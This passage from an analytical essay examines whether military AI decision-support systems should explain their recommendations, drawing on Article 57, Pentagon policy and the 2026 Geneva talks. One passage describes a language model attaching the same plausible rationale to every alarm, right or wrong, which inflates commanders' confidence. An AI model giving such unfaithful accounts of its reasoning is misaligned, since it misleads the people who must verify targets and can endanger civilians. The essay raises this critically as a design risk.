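Hill and Blair argue that an army that insists on explanations may reject the best advice it gets. They expect advanced AI to find strategies that people would miss, and they think the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be to understand. Their best-known example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go masters at first took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive. A commander who demanded a convincing reason might reject such a move and lose to an enemy who didn't ask for one.

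However, advice that looks like a mistake may be one. Suppose an AI recommends 20 plans that a commander's staff can't make sense of, of which 2 are brilliant and 18 are bad. A commander who can't tell them apart should reject them all, unless a brilliant plan gains more than nine times as much as a bad one loses. Commanders also can't test an AI's judgement by repeating a war, as AlphaGo's developers could by running any number of games with fixed rules.

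Hill and Blair propose comparing the answers of several independently developed AI systems as an alternative to explanations. The proposal is modeled on artillery practice, where gunners fire only if separate calculations agree. If the systems agree, their recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, a person investigates.

This could work well for labels. If three systems each mislabel one truck in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one truck in 1,000. But if half of each system's errors come from the same outdated database, all three will be wrong about roughly 50 in 1,000.

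The proposal conflicts with the argument behind it when a strategy is original. If each system independently has a one in ten chance of finding a brilliant plan, all three will find it only once in 1,000 attempts. When any system finds it, the three will nearly always disagree, and the plan will go to a person who, if Hill and Blair are right, can't understand it.

### What the law requires of a commander

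The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most international lawyers think these basic duties bind every state as customary law.

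"Feasible" generally means what is practically possible in the circumstances. Many states also hold that a commander's decision should be judged on the information reasonably available at the time.

Article 57 doesn't mention explanations. A commander may rely on a scout's report without knowing how the scout recognised a launcher. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, points to a lack of clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand an AI system.

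An explanation can help with verification if it adds information about the target or leads someone to look for more. For example, a rationale that cites an intercepted message might help in this way.

An unfaithful explanation can make verification worse, because it may look like a second piece of evidence. In the earlier example of a launcher detector, 28 per cent of the alarms were right, but if an analyst saw a raised tube, the chance that an alarm was right rose to about 80 per cent. If a language model writes "raised launch tube visible" beside every alarm, right or wrong, the sentence adds no information and the chance is still 28 per cent. A commander who treats it as an analyst's observation will be far too confident, and may decide that no further check is needed.

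Whether that commander has broken the law would depend partly on what other checks were feasible. But once armies know that written rationales are often unfaithful, it will be harder to argue that relying on a rationale alone was reasonable.

The law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Perry notes that concepts such as "doubting" describe human thought and are hard to translate into software. A model's score of 0.9 can still leave much doubt, because most high-scoring alarms could be false in an area with few launchers.

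### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The duty to verify a target applies however the attacker found it. The newer rules on military AI differ in what they cover.

| Rule | Status | Applies to | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding treaty | All attacks | Verify targets and take feasible precautions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding Pentagon policy | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Understandable controls, training and realistic tests |
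| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Military AI, including decision support | Train users to understand the system's limits |
| Geneva talks | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 | Autonomous weapons | Undecided |

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand. Wood notes that the Pentagon also counts explainability among the relevant factors. The directive covers weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. Software that only ranks targets for a staff is not a weapon, but the directive could cover the same function if a manufacturer built it into one.

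The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of commitments the United States proposed in 2023, covers AI that gives advice. Its training clause calls on states to make sure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand what it can and can't do. This training should help them judge when to use it and reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause comes closest to a rule about calibrating operators' trust, and it relies on training rather than explanations.

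On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

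The result may well include an explainability requirement. The group's draft report from July 2026 would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC called this provision essential, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep it.

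Such a rule could not help anyone calibrate trust during an attack because, as Wood points out, nobody is there to read the explanation when a weapon acts without human oversight, so it can be useful only before or after. The talks also leave out systems that advise a human decision-maker. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other uses of military AI that may be more influential.

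### Explanations for testers and investigators

Even if explanations never helped operators judge a recommendation, they could still help people find faults before an army fields a system, review a strike afterwards and work out who was responsible.

The case for post-hoc explanations is strongest in testing. A report by FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, concluded that explanation methods were mainly useful to developers for finding bugs, according to a summary by the Inclusive Design Research Centre. Wood reaches a similar conclusion. One reason is that developers can compare many cases. Suppose a paint pattern causes 60 of a detector's 200 false alarms. An operator who sees one heat map with a warm patch on the paint can't tell what the patch means. An engineer who looks at all 200 maps may notice the same patch in 60 of them, and can then change the paint in the test pictures to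 see whether the alarms disappear, losing only an afternoon if the maps are misleading.

For a review after a strike, good records matter more than an explanation produced at the time. Perry recommends logging a model's inputs, processing steps and outputs for investigators, as a flight recorder does. If the army has also kept the version of the model that was used, investigators can apply several explanation methods later, or rerun the model without a suspect report to see whether the recommendation changes. With a new model every month, the army would have to archive a dozen versions a year. The record should also include what the operator saw and for how long. Any written rationale shown to the operator is good evidence of what the operator was told, but much weaker evidence of what the model did.

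Explanations can help assign responsibility by tracing an error to its source. If the recommendation came from an old record, investigators can ask who maintained the database. If it came from a paint pattern, they can ask how the developer tested the model. But blame also depends on what people knew and what their duties were, and an explanation of the model cannot show either.

Perry writes that AI can't relieve commanders of their responsibility, but also that responsibility should rest with a system's creators until policy is clearer. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold a handler responsible for a dog's mistakes, and his analogy suggests the same for an AI's operator. On-screen explanations could make this less fair to operators. An army could cite an explanation as proof that an operator knew the model's reasons, even if the operator had only 43 seconds to read them and no way to check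 them.

There is therefore still reason to require explanations even if they don't help operators calibrate their trust, but the rule would be different. Suppliers would have to give testers access to the model, and armies would have to keep the inputs, outputs and model versions that investigators need. Explanations could be slow and complex, but their faithfulness would matter more, because engineers and investigators need to know what the model actually did.

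One objection is that it seems wrong to withhold an explanation the system can produce. After a mistaken strike, an army would struggle to defend withholding an explanation that would have exposed the error. It could offer explanations on request, but then they might count as reasonably available information, and a commander who didn't ask for one might have to say why. A better answer is to plant errors in the recommendations, test the display on the staff who will use it, and show explanations by default only if they help staff catch more of the errors without rejecting many more correct recommendations.
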